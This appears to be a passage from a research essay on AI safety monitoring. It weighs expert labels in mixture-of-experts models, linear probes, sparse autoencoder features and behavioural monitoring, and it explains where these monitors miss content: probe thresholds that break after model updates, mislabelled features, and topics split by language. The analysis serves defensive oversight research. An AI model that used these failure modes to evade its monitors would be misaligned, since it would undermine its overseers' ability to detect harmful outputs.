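Lasy and colleagues' test of expert explanations gives a rough idea of how a labelled expert would perform. In one version for the smaller gpt-oss model, the judge's guesses about when an expert would run had a precision of 47% and a recall of 64%, and the expert ran on 15% of the passages. For 1,000 passages with the same mix, those figures give:

| | Judge expects the expert to run | Judge doesn't expect it | Total |
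|---|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 96 | 54 | 150 |
| Expert doesn't run | 108 | 742 | 850 |
| Total | 204 | 796 | 1,000 |

The explanation catches 96 of the 150 true cases, misses 54 and raises about 108 false alarms.

A monitor would use the label in the other direction, inferring from the expert running that the passage fits the description, so precision and recall swap. If the judge is right about which passages fit, 204 do, and the expert runs on 96 of them. The monitor would therefore miss 53% of the passages that fit, and 36% of its alarms would be false.

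These figures are averages, and individual experts vary. The average F1 score was 0.495, lower than the 0.54 that a single expert with the average precision and recall would score. A monitor could choose the experts with the best labels, if those were also the experts that mattered.

The table also covers only one of the two steps a safety monitor needs. It measures how well a description matches an expert's activity, but not whether the described content is dangerous. Errors in judging danger would add to any errors in the descriptions.

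### Switching off experts to remove a subject

The EMO paper also proposes disabling groups of experts. A children's app could run without the groups for gambling or adult content, and a developer could make biomedical knowledge available only to some users. Today developers often try to keep such material out of the training data, which restricts it for every user.

EMO's published tests don't yet show that deleting a subject's experts would remove the model's ability in that subject. They show that the experts chosen for a subject can handle it without the others, but removal also requires that the others can't handle it without them. If two groups of experts can each answer biology questions, the model will still be able to answer them after either group is deleted. Removing FlexOlmo's news expert mainly hurt news writing, which is the right kind of evidence, but people had assigned that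 expert its data in advance.

Removal is likely to be incomplete when the splits are finer. Other experts may hold most of Qwen3's Java features, so switching off its Java expert could leave most of the subject in place. Switching off an expert that cuts across subjects, such as one for formulas, makes the model worse at formulas in both physics and economics without removing any subject.

Figures from Zhou and colleagues help estimate the damage from bundles. The table covers the experts that hold a disproportionate number of the exclusive neurons for a given kind of text.

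| Model | Share of all experts | Share of the exclusive neurons they hold | Extra share of routing for their own kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 16% | 83% | 26 points |
| OLMoE | 17% | 72% | 14 points |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 66% | 4 points |

The last column compares the share of routing that goes to these experts on their own kind of text with the share on other kinds. In Qwen1.5-MoE the difference is so small that switching them off would disturb other subjects almost as much as their own. Even in Qwen3, 17% of the exclusive neurons are outside these experts. In all six models, most of the important neurons aren't exclusive to one subject. A developer who wanted to remove medicine could disable neurons instead of experts, which would be more precise, but would still have to decide what to do about neurons that medicine shares with chat or mathematics.

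When a model has categories that people haven't named, removing the experts labelled with a subject may leave part of a dangerous ability in an expert nobody associated with that subject, and may also remove a harmless ability unnoticed because no exam tests for it. How much this matters depends on the purpose. Removing most of the gambling content may be good enough for a children's app with other filters, but a developer who wants to withhold dangerous biology needs much stronger evidence.

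### Detectors for a known concept

A detector, which researchers usually call a probe, is a small classifier that reads a hidden state. In its simplest form it computes a score

s = w · h + b

and raises an alarm if s reaches a threshold. Developers learn w and b from examples that people have labelled, such as prompts that do and don't ask for help with a cyberattack. The detector needs the concept to be readable and makes no demands on how the experts divide their work.

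That makes it robust to several kinds of divergence. A weighted sum can combine Java and Python into "programming" if the training examples include both. One expert handling both spices and preprocessor directives needn't cause confusion, because the hidden state may still separate them. But the method can't detect categories that people have no concept of, because nobody can label examples of them.

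Cross-cutting properties can mislead a detector when they happen to correlate with the labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT in which the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers trained an ordinary detector on this dataset and ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, where it was most active on punctuation. Such a detector would score well on similar data but fail if the endings were made consistent.

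Detectors need little extra compute because they use hidden states the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes them as a cost-effective way to catch misuse of Google's models, but fragile when inputs change. In particular, detectors trained on short inputs did not work well on very long ones. The paper tests four techniques for reducing this drop in performance.

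A change to the model can also break a detector. Suppose the alarm goes off at a score of 0.5 or above, three harmless prompts score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two dangerous ones score 0.7 and 0.8. If an update raises every score by 0.3, two of the harmless prompts set off the alarm. If it lowers every score by 0.3, one of the dangerous prompts goes undetected. Either way, every dangerous prompt still scores above every harmless one, so a test of ranking would not reveal the problem.

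*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that this happens in practice. Checking the ranking missed most of the damaging updates, while measuring the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of them. A general test for changes in the hidden states also caught most, but it flagged about half of the harmless updates too.

### Detectors against sparse autoencoder features

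Someone who wants to track a known concept could look for an autoencoder feature that already represents it. Kantamneni and colleagues compared detectors trained on autoencoder features with ordinary detectors trained on the hidden state of Gemma 2, a Google model, at the last token. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they chose the autoencoder features that differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them.

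They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a true case higher than a false one, so 0.5 is chance. The feature-based detectors did best on only 2.2% of the datasets. They had no overall advantage when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other or when some of the labels were wrong. They often did worse on inputs that differed from the training examples.

Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for features, but it used only one dataset and let the features draw on every token of the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues let features use every token on 60 datasets, the features' win rate rose to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary detectors also had a good way to use every token, so the weak comparison had produced much of the apparent advantage.

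*Position* reviews a second large test, on 500 concepts, in which four other methods beat the features. One was simply to ask a language model whether the text contained the concept. The paper also gives a reason to expect such results. An autoencoder only approximately rebuilds the hidden state, so its features can't contain more information than the original and usually contain less.

Lasy and colleagues did find an advantage for features in a different task, predicting which experts would run. In a middle layer of gpt-oss, features reached an F1 score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for neurons. The researchers limited every method to the same small number of active values per token, which makes this a fair test of which description is more compact. Compactness helps a human reader, but the result doesn't show that features would beat a detector that could use the whole hidden state.

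### Searching a list of features

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for has no examples to train a detector on. A list of labelled features may help in that case, and *Position* argues that autoencoders are best at discovery. All the poor results above came from tasks where someone specified the concept beforehand. Better results have come from open questions, such as what makes people click on a headline or which concepts a model uses while adding.

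In one of the paper's examples, which bears directly on safety, researchers searched data that developers use for training, looking for features that predicted which of two model responses people preferred. They found that people often preferred the toxic response. The researchers didn't need to suspect this in advance, whereas they would have had to think of toxicity first to build a detector for it.

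Searching by label is less reliable. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so an auditor who searched the labels for "Italy" would not find it. Another feature separated Obama-era headlines from others with an AUC of 0.78, although it was active on strings of numbers. An auditor who relied on the score alone would think the feature was related to politics.

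A feature's label can also be correct but too broad. One feature labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature wasn't active on the French phrase at all. The model divides this topic by language, which the label doesn't show. A monitor built on such a feature would miss the same content in another language.

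Enlarging the autoencoder may not fill these gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that besides adding concepts that smaller autoencoders lacked, larger ones may learn narrower combinations of existing concepts, partly because this makes the features sparser. A longer list of features can therefore make a subject harder to track by spreading its activity over more entries. Bundles should be less common among features than among experts, since autoencoders are designed to separate mixed signals, but a label that names only half of a mixed feature would mislead an auditor in the same way.

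*Position* answers worries about unreliable features by pointing out that researchers can check a discovery without using the features. Once a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, people can mark which headlines mention protests and count the clicks. The feature is useful for suggesting the idea even if it misses some of those headlines, but a monitor that relies on the feature would miss them too.

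This defence depends on being able to say what the concept is. *Position* calls a concept unknown if the researcher doesn't know beforehand that it answers the question, even if the concept itself is familiar, like surprise. Its successes are therefore mostly discoveries about named categories. If a category had no name, people couldn't mark examples of it, so they couldn't do the check that makes unreliable features tolerable. The list might still include a feature for that category, which a set of trained detectors wouldn't, but someone would have to recognise that the feature's label was wrong.

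The advantage over simpler tools also needs testing case by case. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a feature active on ungrammatical sentences exposed many errors in a well-known grammar dataset. They then found that an ordinary detector exposed such errors too. The feature was more accurate than the detector on the mislabelled sentences, so it still added something, but less than it first appeared to.

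### Behaviour, intervention and training

One reply is to test what a model does instead of examining its parts. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence, none of which has to come from inside the model. Internal evidence isn't always better, either. *Detection Without Correction* found that in every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output indicated hallucination at least as well as the internal detector did. The internal detector's advantage was that it could give a warning before the model wrote anything.

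Behavioural tests still need human categories, because someone has to decide which outputs count as harmful. This is much less of a problem than it is when labelling experts, since harm to people is a human category to begin with. But behavioural tests can miss cases that look harmless from outside, like the photograph in front of the vault's camera. Watching actions alone also seems to be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

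Another reply is to keep the labels but check them by intervention. If a feature is labelled "rabbit", strengthening or removing it should change what the model writes about rabbits. *Position* describes a case in which this worked. A model wrote the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Before it started the second line, a feature for "rabbit" became active, and the model ended that line with "rabbit". Interventions confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

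Testing labels by intervention matters because most labels describe when a part is active, and a monitor often needs to know what the part does. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) draws this distinction for features labelled from the texts that activate them most. But an intervention tests only the effects that somebody thought to measure. Removing one transistor from the MOS 6502 stopped one game and not the others, but naming the transistor after that game would still have been wrong. Intervention is useful for rejecting bad labels but doesn't help much in finding missing ones, because an unnamed category gives no prediction to test.

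The remaining option is to train models whose parts are easier to name. EMO shows that training can make groups of experts correspond to topics with a small loss in performance. According to Lasy and colleagues, routing also becomes easier to interpret in models with a very large number of experts, but that number is higher than is efficient. Developers would have to accept some loss of performance or efficiency for the sake of oversight.

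Legible training helps most with the first two uses, because they depend on how the model organises its parts. It does little for dangers that don't correspond to a topic. EMO's groups for health, politics and film reviews would still match their subjects while the model wrote a persuasive but false article about a vaccine. A monitor that compared the text's topic with the active experts would find a match.
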